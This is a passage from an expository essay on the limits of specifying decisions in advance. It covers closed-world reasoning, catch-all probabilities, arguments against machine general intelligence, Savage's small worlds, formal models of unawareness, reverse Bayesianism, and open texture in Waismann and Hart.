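The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose Clark's family doctor has noted that she is allergic to either penicillin or sulfa drugs, but he can't remember which. Neither allergy follows from the note, so under the assumption she has neither, which contradicts the note. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of simple facts and if–then rules that each have a single conclusion, but what people know about a patient often doesn't fit that form.

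### A probability for "something else"

Another way to deal with an unfinished list is to give whatever is missing a probability. Take the mechanic from the first section, whose car will not start because of a mouse nest in the air intake. Before looking, the mechanic gives a flat battery 60%, an empty tank 25%, a faulty starter motor 10% and "something else" 5%. Then the engine turns over briskly and the gauge shows half a tank. This would be very surprising on any of the listed explanations, so suppose its probability is 2% with a flat battery, 1% with an empty tank (the gauge might be broken) and 2% with a faulty starter. If its probability given an unlisted cause is *ℓ*, the updated probability of "something else" is

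$$\frac{0.05\,\ell}{0.0165+0.05\,\ell}$$

The answer is about 6% if *ℓ* is 2%, and about 60% if *ℓ* is 50%. But the mechanic can't work out *ℓ* from the words "something else", because a mouse nest and a severed fuel line would produce different symptoms. Records of a thousand similar breakdowns would help estimate both *ℓ* and the original 5%, so the method works best for cases that repeat. Even then, it can show that the cause is probably not on the list, but not that the mechanic should look in the air intake.

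McCarthy rejected probabilities for a more basic reason. People settle on the normal picture, with a boat and no bridge, before any other possibility occurs to them, so they have not set up a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. A catch-all category avoids part of this objection, since someone can assign it 5% without having thought of sea monsters.

### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

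Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody could list all the uses of even a simple object. Besides driving screws, people use screwdrivers to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can be a paperweight or the chassis of a tractor, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. This matters for listing facts because an object's relevant properties depend on its use. A parts catalogue gives the dimensions of an engine block's cylinders, but probably not the sharpness of its corners.

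Their argument runs as follows.

1. The uses of an object depend on the goals, abilities and surroundings of whoever uses it. These keep changing, so nobody can list the uses in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. That an engine block makes a good paperweight does not imply that it will open a coconut.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from categories, properties and operations that its designers have fixed, at least implicitly.
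4. So an algorithm cannot discover a use that its starting categories do not already imply. Organisms can, and therefore no algorithm can do everything that organisms do.

The first premise is plausible, but a procedure may still be able to generate a set that nobody can list. Schoolchildren, for example, learn a method for doing any multiplication, though nobody can write down every one. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program would find that an engine block can be used to open coconuts if it had the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, plus a rule that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them. Neither the facts nor the rule includes this use. General knowledge about shape, weight and hardness implies a huge number of uses that no designer has considered. The second premise doesn't prevent this, since the program derives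 the use from the block's properties and not from its other uses.

Roli and colleagues would not count this as real novelty, because the use was implicit from the start. In that sense no theorem is new either, since it is already implicit in the axioms. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone trying to open a coconut.

They have a better point about search. Their robot has an engine block and is meant to open a coconut. It might bump into the block and learn that it is hard and sharp, but it cannot tell that this is progress and that pushing the block to the left is not. If the solution takes several such steps, the robot may get no sign of success until the end. People face the same difficulty. The authors think organisms overcome it because things matter to them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains this by saying that living things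 make themselves and can therefore set their own goals. He was still defending a similar view in *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), a Brain Inspired podcast interview about the ability to judge which problems are worth solving.

Roli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested in a laboratory the basic abilities their account of organisms relies on, so the account is still a hypothesis. It also matters less when people supply the goal, such as when a hospital wants to know whether an antibiotic is safe.

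### Complex systems and adequate models

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. Slightly shortened, their argument is:

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence would have to be a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
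3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So a machine with human-level general intelligence is impossible.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in a review of the book, counts seven features in its definition of a complex system. For example, such a system gains and loses elements, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. Patients, economies and governments all seem to be complex in this sense. If the third premise is true, no list of variables, however long, will yield good enough predictions of their behaviour for the purposes Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

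*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) bases the formal core of its argument on the fact that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over many copies at one moment equals the average over one copy's long history. This equality fails in a betting game that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average over a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player loses about 5% a round in the long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Anyone who uses the crowd's average to predict how one player will do will be badly wrong, and a doctor can make the same mistake by applying the average result of a trial to one patient.

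But a complete mathematical model of this game fits in two sentences. So non-ergodicity by itself rules out a shortcut but doesn't prevent modelling. Modelling becomes much harder if the rules change in ways nobody can anticipate, which is again the problem of open systems.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that nobody can build the required models with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith claim a stronger, mathematical impossibility, citing the halting problem as an example. But the halting proof covers every possible procedure, while they review only existing kinds of model. Rapaport adds that the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

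Both critics also doubt that anyone needs such a good model. Rapaport points out that people do not prove that they will drive safely, and that a self-driving car would be worth having if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Jonathan Simon questions in what sense people cope with hurricanes, since their best tools are imperfect computer models. If that counts as coping, a machine does not need better models, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either.

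Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, write that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather, though people plan harvests and evacuations around forecasts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* similarly allows that mathematics can model complex systems approximately and for limited purposes. A dosing protocol has a limited purpose, as do most of the rules that hospitals and governments use. As with the village well in the previous section, the approximation has to be good enough for the decision.

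### Models that read text and images

In nearly all these examples a designer writes down the inputs. A learned model does not need such a list. It takes in a document as a string of word fragments, or a photograph as a grid of pixels, and training on many examples adjusts it to respond to the patterns that helped with its task. Suppose Clark's family doctor had written in a letter that her daughter remembered a bad reaction to some antibiotic. The hospital's table has no column for this, but a model that processes the letter can use the information. Officials during the Thule alarm knew that Khrushchev was in New York, and a program that processed newspapers could have had that information too.

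Roli and colleagues anticipated this reply, answering that a learned model's categories are still fixed implicitly, by how its designers represent the data and by the training task. Designers do choose the pixels and the alphabet, but fixing the alphabet barely restricts the facts that people can report in it. The 26 letters of English are enough to report a bridge upstream, and a camera can photograph a mouse nest without anyone having defined a variable for mouse nests.

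Training also helps with the qualification problem. A model that has processed thousands of accounts of people in boats can learn that leaks and missing oars are worth checking for, and sea monsters are not, without a programmer specifying this. Its expectations are still conjectures, like those of McCarthy's program, and a leak that nobody mentions will make them wrong just as easily.

By 2026 the reply had considerable practical support. The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book has a section headed "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", but programs that converse fluently about almost anything are now in everyday use, and nobody had to build a predictive model of the brain to make them. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) nevertheless kept the core argument in the second edition. They may be right that such programs understand nothing, but a hospital that wants a summary of a patient's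 letters has more need to know whether the summary is accurate. The success of these programs also weakens the observation, in the 2025 paper on achieving artificial general intelligence from the first section, that a human has usually simplified the problem before the computer starts, because no human has to choose the variables when the input is a letter or a photograph.

It is harder to say whether learned models can find uses that nobody has listed. If a language model now suggested opening a coconut on an engine block, that would be little evidence that they can, because Roli and colleagues have already published the idea. A fair test would need a use that was missing from the model's training data.

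A model that reads everything can still fail when circumstances change. *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan, 2022), an essay on law, draws on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's two conditions for machine learning, which are that there is a pattern to detect and that the context stays similar enough for it to recur. Fagan suggests that if the champion Ke Jie could change the rules of go so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Even a program that could read the new rule, for which AlphaGo has no input, would still have to work out how to play well under it.

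The more stubborn limit is on facts that nobody recorded. Suppose that many cases have the same record, that a fraction *q* of them need one treatment and that the rest need another. Any procedure that depends on the record alone must treat them all alike or choose at random, so its expected error rate is at least

$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

If 20 of 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin and nothing in their files is correlated with the allergy, any procedure that uses the files to sort the allergic from the rest will get at least 20 wrong on average, even if the files differ in other ways. Neither a bigger model nor a doctor with only the same files can do better. Statistics can still help, because anyone who knows that 2% are allergic may decide to give all 1,000 patients a different antibiotic.

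Otherwise somebody has to find out more. The doctor at Clark's bedside can look for a medical bracelet or phone Clark's daughter. So can a program that has a camera or can ask a nurse to make the call. When a person does better than a program here, this may be because the person got another fact in time, not because they made better use of the facts both had.

With free text, whoever writes the notes makes some of the decisions about what to include that the designer would otherwise make. If a nurse leaves out a remark by the patient's daughter because it seems unimportant, the model never receives it. Photographs and recordings are less selective, since they often capture things that nobody meant to record. But an experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong without being able to put it into words, and the file may then contain no sign of it.

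## Decision theory when some possibilities have not been thought of

Clark's doctor does not know whether Clark is allergic to penicillin but knows that some people are. A model of the decision can therefore include a state in which Clark is allergic and one in which she is not. In the 1940s no doctor could have included a state in which a patient had AIDS, because nobody had conceived of the disease. This is called unawareness, and it is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, which starts from a complete list of states.

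### Acts, states and consequences

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In it, an act is something the decision-maker can do, and a consequence is what she ends up with. A state describes the world fully enough to determine which consequence each act would have.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe a traveller who wants to get from Spain to India. She can take a familiar route round the Cape of Good Hope, or sail west, which nobody has tried. As far as she can see, either voyage will end in India or at the bottom of the sea, so there are four states. Suppose she gives them these probabilities:

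| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the Cape | India | Sunk | India | Sunk |
| Sail west | India | India | Sunk | Sunk |
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

If reaching India is worth 10 to her and sinking is worth 0, the Cape route has an expected utility of 10 × (0.45 + 0.35) = 8 and the western route 10 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 5, so she should go round the Cape. States 1 and 4 make no difference to this choice, because both routes have the same result in each. Savage made this a general requirement, called the sure-thing principle.

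Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this principle and his other axioms will act as though she had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility. The probabilities are subjective, in that they describe her own betting behaviour. If she is equally willing to bet on the western voyage succeeding or on a fair coin landing heads, her probability for the voyage succeeding is one half. The theory doesn't require these probabilities to be accurate. She also assigns no probability to there being a continent between Spain and India, because the table has no column for it.

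### Small worlds

Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes the passage in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a reply to the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore uses the proverbs to define Savage's terms "small world" and "large world". It is always feasible to look before leaping in a small world, while a large world has some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. According to Binmore, Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

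Binmore explains the restriction by where the probabilities come from. In textbooks, the decision-maker usually starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before the evidence arrives, and revises it by Bayes's rule. On Binmore's reading of Savage, she first imagines each course that events might take, asks what she would believe after it, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent, and only then arrives at a prior.

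Suppose the traveller gives the western route a 50% chance of success. She asks herself what chance she would give it if fresh driftwood washed up from the west, and answers 80%. If none did, she would say 60%. These answers conflict, because her present figure has to be a weighted average of the other two, and no average of 80 and 60 is 50. She might decide that a lack of driftwood would be worse news than she had supposed, and lower the 60% to 40%. If she gives driftwood a 25% chance, her answers now fit, since 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. She can then recover all of them from one prior by Bayes's rule, which here serves to keep her judgements consistent.

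The axioms show that 50, 80 and 60 are inconsistent, but not which of them to change. Savage faced the same problem when the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in Paris that Savage's answers to a set of choices between gambles contradicted his own theory. Savage revised his answers. So even in a small world, the formal theory relies on a process of revision that nobody has formalised. In a large world, the traveller can't finish that process, because she can't ask herself what she would believe after finding something she has never imagined.

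Binmore would keep Savage's theory but rejects the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation. He thinks the theory describes an idealised decision-maker. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, instead takes Savage to have argued that people ought to follow it, and objects that the argument depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted. The restriction to small worlds matters on either reading, because people can't follow advice to weigh every state if they can't list the states.

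### Known odds, ambiguity and unawareness

Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) extends a distinction made by the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision-maker can list all the relevant possibilities and give them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can list them all but has difficulty with the probabilities. Under unawareness, she can't list them all.

An urn can illustrate risk, ambiguity and unawareness. Suppose it contains 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, which is a known risk. The chance of drawing white could be anything from zero to two thirds, which is ambiguity. A player who has never considered that an urn might contain anything but balls, and is stung by a wasp inside it, was unaware of that possibility.

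Theorists have proposed many rules for decisions under ambiguity. A cautious player, for example, might calculate a bet's expected utility under each possible proportion of white balls and judge the bet by the lowest result. But these proportions only describe balls, so the rule doesn't account for the wasp.

Unawareness also differs from giving something a probability of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it will not happen, and would bet everything she owns on that. A person who is unaware of the event has no view on whether it will happen.

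### Watson, the dog and the cat

Economists generally describe knowledge with a state space too. An event is a set of states, and a person knows the event if it includes every state she considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) argued that this framework cannot represent unawareness, although several economists in the 1990s had thought it could.

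Their main example adapts a Sherlock Holmes story. A house has a dog, which would bark at a human intruder, and a cat, which would howl at a strange dog. One night neither makes a sound. Holmes infers that nobody broke in, but Watson draws no conclusion from the silence.

| State | What Watson hears | States he considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: human intruder | Barking | *a* |
| *b*: canine intruder | Howling | *b* |
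| *c*: no intruder | Nothing | *a*, *b* and *c* |

*K*(*E*) is the set of states in which Watson knows the event *E*. State *a* is the only one in which he knows that there was a human intruder, so *K*({*a*}) = {*a*}. In *b* he knows that he doesn't know it, because he has heard the howling and considers only *b* possible. In *c* he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he considers *a* possible, and in *a* he would know it.

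In ordinary ignorance, people know what they don't know. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed, for example, is aware that they don't know the result. Watson's condition in *c* is more like that of the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a new house and did not foresee that city regulations would forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Hart did not know that he didn't know about the regulations.

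But Watson knows too much in this model. He seems to be unaware of a human intruder only in state *c*, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the event {*c*}. He never knows {*c*}, because he doesn't consider *c* alone possible in any state. "Watson does not know {*c*}" is therefore true in all three states, and in this kind of model he knows whatever is true in every state. So in state *c* Watson knows that he doesn't know that he is unaware of a human intruder. He could hardly know this without having thought of a human intruder.

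### The theorem and its proof

Dekel and colleagues proved that the difficulty does not depend on the details of this example. Let *U*(*E*) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of *E*, and Ω the set of all states. They assume:

- Plausibility. An agent who is unaware of *E* doesn't know *E*, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- *KU* introspection. She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event, so *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty.
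- *AU* introspection. If she is unaware of *E*, she is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.
- Necessitation. She always knows Ω, the event that is true in every state. This is an assumption about knowledge and not about unawareness, and the usual models all include it.

The proof is short.

1. Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of *E*.
2. By *AU* introspection, she is unaware of the event *U*(*E*).
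3. By plausibility, applied to *U*(*E*), she doesn't know that she doesn't know *U*(*E*).
4. By *KU* introspection, there is no state in which she knows *U*(*E*). So "she doesn't know *U*(*E*)" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together imply that she doesn't know Ω. This contradicts necessitation, so there is no state in which she is unaware of *E*.

In symbols:

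$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing$$

The theorem doesn't apply to Watson because he violates *AU* introspection. Dekel and colleagues show that dropping necessitation doesn't help much, because an agent who knows everything that follows from what she knows will know nothing at all if she is unaware of even one event. In their model without either assumption, she can be unaware of some things and know others, but she can also be aware of a possibility and not know that it is either true or false. If they rule this out, an agent who is unaware of anything is again unaware of everything.

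The problem arises because each state represents both a way the world might be, as the economist building the model sees it, and a possibility as Watson sees it. "There was an intruder or there was not" and "it rained or it did not" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as the same event. It therefore can't represent Watson as knowing the second without ever having thought about the first. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding subjective states, in which a proposition that the agent hasn't thought of is neither true nor false.

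### Fritz and Lederman's objection

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it establishes the claim in the title of the 1998 paper. The theorem assumes that the axioms about unawareness hold in every state, but the arguments for the axioms apply only to "real" states, which represent the kinds of situations the model is intended to describe. Other states only represent what the agent considers possible. For example, an economist modelling rational traders who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which the traders are irrational, without predicting that any of them will be.

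To show that this matters, Fritz and Lederman construct a standard model with one real state and two others. Necessitation holds in every state. In the real state, all three axioms about unawareness hold and the agent is unaware of something. *KU* introspection fails in one of the other states, where the agent knows that she is unaware of *E*. So "she doesn't know *U*(*E*)" is not true in every state, and step 4 of the proof fails.

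They have an argument for including such a state, though it may look like a trick. According to steps 2 and 3, an unaware agent doesn't know that she doesn't know *U*(*E*). The usual way to represent an agent not knowing something is to include a state in which it is false. Here that has to be a state in which she does know *U*(*E*). I find no reason in the 1998 axioms to forbid this, since Dekel and colleagues allow the laws of logic to fail in subjective states.

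Fritz and Lederman then prove a different result against standard models. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and that anyone who is aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of each part. Then someone who is aware of even one event *E* is aware of every event. *E* is the same event as "*E* and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so she is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so she is aware of the empty event too. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and *F*", whatever *F* is, so she is aware of *F*. The assumptions need to hold only in the state where she is aware of *E*.

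Fritz and Lederman respond by questioning whether awareness of "*p* and *q*" always brings awareness of each part, because "aware" has several meanings. It can mean attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it. In Conan Doyle's original story, Inspector Gregory has not attended to the dog's silence, but he understands Holmes at once. Someone asked in 1800 about the price of computers would not have had the concept of a computer. Fritz and Lederman argue that standard models may suit two of these meanings, though perhaps not the third.

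These meanings also matter for the claim that some decisions cannot be specified. A surgeon who forgets to ask about allergies has overlooked something familiar, and a checklist can prevent that. But nobody can put an item on a checklist without having the concept of it. Hart had the concept of a planning regulation, so a checklist could have helped him.

### Describing somebody else's unawareness

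Economists have since built several kinds of model in which people know some things and are unaware of others. Schipper compares them using the example of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce their value by $20, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other has in mind.

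A model that Schipper developed with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier has four state spaces. The richest covers both a possible lawsuit and a possible innovation, two smaller ones cover only the lawsuit or only the innovation, and the smallest covers neither. The owner reasons in the lawsuit space, where a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer in the innovation space, where it is worth $100 or $120. At a price of $100, each sees a possible gain and no possible loss.

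The economist can write down the full space because he or she has thought of both events. The buyer could not have drawn the same diagram because she had not thought of the lawsuit, and showing it to her would make her aware of it. So a modeller can formally represent an agent's unawareness, but the agent can't list the particular things she is unaware of. She may still know that there are some, because *KU* introspection only rules out knowing which.

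A doctor and the designer of a medical program can both fail to think of a possibility, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either. An outsider who has thought of a missing possibility can point out the gap in a program's state space, and a program may list a possibility that had not occurred to the doctor. But the economist with the four spaces may also have overlooked a possibility, such as a fire at the factory.

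### What to believe after a discovery

If the buyer hears of the lawsuit after all, she can't use Bayes's rule to revise her beliefs. The rule rules out states and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it never adds a state, and a state with zero probability stays at zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising beliefs when the state space grows.

There are several kinds of discovery. Columbus found a new consequence of sailing west, and the inventors of option trading gave investors a new act. Sometimes people discover a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

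New consequences and new acts change the state space differently. The traveller's table has two acts, two consequences and four states. A third consequence that could follow from either route would add five states to the original four, making nine. A third route would instead split each of the original four states in two, making eight.

Under reverse Bayesianism, the relative likelihoods of the old events survive. If π is the old set of probabilities and π′ the new one, then for any two old states *s* and *t*

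$$\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(t)}=\frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi'(t)}$$

where, if the discovery has split an old state, π′ is the total for its parts. If the traveller learns that there may be a continent in the way and gives the new states 20% between them, the old states shrink from 0.45, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.15 to 0.36, 0.04, 0.28 and 0.12. Ruling out the new states and applying Bayes's rule would restore the original figures, hence the name.

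Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that the traveller's attitude to lotteries with known odds stays the same after the discovery. Another is that if two acts have the same results in all the new states, she ranks them by their results in the old states, as she did before. This assumption resembles the sure-thing principle, applied across a change in the state space. Schipper reports that experiments by Ma and Schipper failed to refute the assumption about lotteries, but the participants only learned of extra prizes, a much smaller discovery than that of America.

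### Many answers that satisfy the rule

Schipper gives an example in which the agent begins with a probability of 2/3 for *p* and 1/3 for "not *p*", and then becomes aware of *q*. Let *p* be the firm's innovation and *q* the lawsuit. These new beliefs satisfy the rule:

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| No innovation | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The innovation is still twice as likely as not. But 2/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 1/6 would also satisfy the rule. The buyer may divide the 2/3 and the 1/3 between "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" in any proportions, so the rule allows any probability of a lawsuit from zero to one.

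Her decision can depend on what the rule leaves open. If a lawsuit costs $20 a share whether or not the innovation succeeds, the beliefs in the table, which put the chance of a lawsuit at 4/6, make a share worth 100 + 20 × 2/3 − 20 × 4/6 = $100. With the other set of beliefs, the chance of a lawsuit is 1/2 and a share is worth about $103.33. If the asking price is $102, she should refuse in the first case and buy in the second.

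Karni and Vierø reply that this is no worse than the ordinary theory. Savage's axioms don't determine the traveller's prior either, and economists infer it from her choices. They could infer the probability of a lawsuit from the buyer's choices in the same way. This is a good defence of the rule as a theory of consistent choice. It doesn't help the buyer, who wants to know what to choose and has to form a new judgement about lawsuits before she can use the formula.

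### Whether the old ratios should survive

The more serious dispute is about whether people should keep their old ratios, as the rule requires. Schipper lists Mahtani, and Steele and Stefánsson, among the rule's critics, and Wenmackers and Romeijn, Bradley, Roussos and De Canson among its defenders. He doubts that people should always keep their old ratios after learning that the state space behind them was defective. He finds the rule more plausible for modest discoveries than for ones that transform a person's outlook.

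A detective story shows why one might doubt it. Suppose Watson thinks the gardener and the butler are equally likely to have stolen a necklace, until he finds prints of the gardener's boots under the window. He thinks there was an 80% chance of finding such prints if the gardener did it and a 20% chance if the butler did, so he now considers the gardener four times as likely as the butler to be the thief. Then it occurs to him for the first time that a thief might borrow somebody else's boots. The prints now count for less against the gardener, and it would be strange for Watson to keep the odds at four to one.

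A defender can answer that Watson should apply the rule to his beliefs from before he found the prints. The gardener and the butler were equally likely then, and they stay so when he thinks of borrowed boots. He then has to reassess the evidence. If he now puts the chance of finding the prints given the butler's guilt at 50%, the ratio of gardener to butler falls from 4 to 80/50 = 1.6. This saves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because Watson has to work out which of his beliefs depended on overlooking a possibility. Doing the same in a medical case with years of notes could be most of the work.

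Schipper adds a technical objection about someone who is not quite sure of her prior. Suppose she gives 90% credence to the view that *p* and "not *p*" are equally likely and 10% to the view that *p* is twice as likely as "not *p*", and acts on whichever view has the most credence. When she becomes aware of *q*, there may be ten equally good ways of extending the first view, which get 9% each, and only one way of extending the second, which keeps its 10%. She now acts on the second view, so the ratio of her probabilities for *p* and "not *p*" jumps from one to two, even though every extension obeys the rule. The jump depends on her picking a single view, and if she averaged over all of them, the ratio would not change.

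### A state for "something I have not thought of"

The traveller can add a catch-all to her list, as the mechanic did with "something else". Karni and Vierø define a consequence *x*₀ as "none of the above". Two routes with three possible consequences each now give nine states, and she can fully describe only the original four.

She can give the catch-all a probability, and it can be different for each act. The Cape route is familiar, so she may be sure that it will end in India or at the bottom of the sea. Suppose she gives the western route a 40% chance of reaching India, a 40% chance of sinking and a 20% chance of something else. If *u* is the value she puts on *x*₀, the expected utility of sailing west is

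$$0.4\times 10+0.4\times 0+0.2\,u=4+0.2\,u$$

The Cape route is still worth 8, so she should sail west only if *u* is more than 20, which is twice the value of reaching India. Karni and Vierø interpret a high *u* as excitement about the unknown and a low *u* as fear of it.

They allow only bets that somebody can settle once the uncertainty is over. The traveller can bet 100 ducats that sailing west will lead to something not on her list. She can also promise to give a friend any new thing she discovers, provided the promise applies only if she discovers one. She can't promise to hand over *x*₀ if she arrives safely in India, because nothing would then count as keeping the promise.

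A discovery may change how much people expect to remain undiscovered. Karni and Vierø observe that each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions. Their model allows the probability of the catch-all to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery, and doesn't determine which. Reverse Bayesianism in its original form is the special case in which this probability is always zero, so people never expect another surprise, however many they have had.

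For cases that repeat, Karni and Vierø cite a rule that goes back to the logician Augustus De Morgan. After someone has observed *N* animals of *t* known species, the probability that the next one belongs to a new species is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). After 20 animals of four species, that is 1/25, or 4%. The traveller has no series of western voyages to count, so her 20% is little more than a guess.

The value *u* is even harder to justify, since it has to cover a rich continent, a whirlpool and everything else she hasn't imagined. A different mood could change it from 5 to 25 and reverse her decision without any new evidence. The catch-all gives her better reason to take precautions that would help with many kinds of surprise, such as packing extra food or keeping enough water to turn back. If she reaches an unknown coast, she has to replace part of *x*₀ with a new consequence and decide what a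 continent is worth, and the number she wrote down in Spain will be of little help.

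## Whether the standard of success can be fixed beforehand

With a perfect map, the traveller could do without the catch-all, but she would still have to decide how much a new continent is worth to her compared with reaching India. The heirs from the first section have the same problem, since no further fact about their ten objects would settle whether nursing their mother should count.

### Open texture

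A standard of success is hard to fix beforehand partly because of the words people use to state it. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945, in a symposium on verifiability. *Open Texture and Analyticity*, by Shapiro and Roberts, compares his contribution with later accounts of language. Waismann imagines someone who says that there is a cat next door, opens the door and sees one. Then the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and learning the word "cat" does not teach anyone which to say. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises Waismann's argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because we cannot envisage them all.

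Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because it concerns cases nobody has foreseen. People unsure whether to call some heads bald could settle the question by agreeing on a number of hairs, but that agreement would not settle whether a head that grows feathers is bald.

Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The giant cat could puzzle us because we do not know whether its parents were cats, which a geneticist could find out. It could also puzzle us because we have no settled practice of calling such a thing a cat, and that puzzle would remain even if we knew every fact, including those about its parents and organs.

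### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes how Hart used the rule in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. The ban clearly applies to cars, but it is uncertain whether it applies to bicycles and roller skates.

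Fuller answered with a case from the core, in which local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that a rule's wording could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong, because nobody needs to debate whether the rule bars a commuter from driving across the grass. Fuller could reply that the commuter's case looks easy only because everyone knows why parks exclude cars. But among people who know this, the wording is enough to settle most cases.

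In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explains the uncertain cases by the fact that all legislators are relatively ignorant of future facts and have relatively indeterminate aims. Legislators who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet there matters more than letting in cars, buses and motorcycles. If they never thought of electric toy cars, they have not decided whether quiet also matters more than the pleasure of the children who drive them. When a toy car appears, an official has to choose between the two, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

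Hart thought that the second handicap came from the first. If the world had a finite number of features, and legislators knew every way these could combine, they could make a rule for every case in advance. On his view, then, complete knowledge would be enough to fix the standard of success beforehand.

That may be too optimistic. Legislators who had thought of the toy car would still have to choose between quiet and the children, and they might disagree, as the heirs do. Complete knowledge would only let them make that choice earlier. Considering every case in advance is also impractical. Forty yes-or-no features can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a legislator who considered one combination a second would need some 35,000 years.

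In some areas legislators can ignore most of the combinations because one feature outweighs nearly everything else. Hart's example is killing, where a rule works well because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to state. How much care a driver should take depends more on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening usually takes little effort, but the delay may be fatal if a passenger is bleeding heavily on the way to hospital. Legislators therefore require "reasonable care" and leave courts to work out what that means case by case. Similarly, they may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let a regulator set the figure after an inquiry. They can recognise beforehand that a rate is extortionate, or too low for any firm to stay in business, but the difficult cases lie in between.

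Legislators could also remove the uncertainty by stipulating a definition. They might define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which would exclude the toy car and, unintentionally, a powered wheelchair. Hart accepts that this makes the law more predictable, but says it settles issues "in advance, but also in the dark". For some purposes that does no harm. For example, it hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, as long as everybody knows. For other purposes, people may be unable to accept a standard they fixed beforehand once they see the case.

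Scholars disagree about how closely Hart's idea matches Waismann's. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, advises against extending Hart's version to the stricter questions that concerned Waismann. The difference suits lawyers, who are much more likely to face Hart's kind of case, such as whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, than Waismann's, such as a cat that rises from the dead.

### Rules for good conduct

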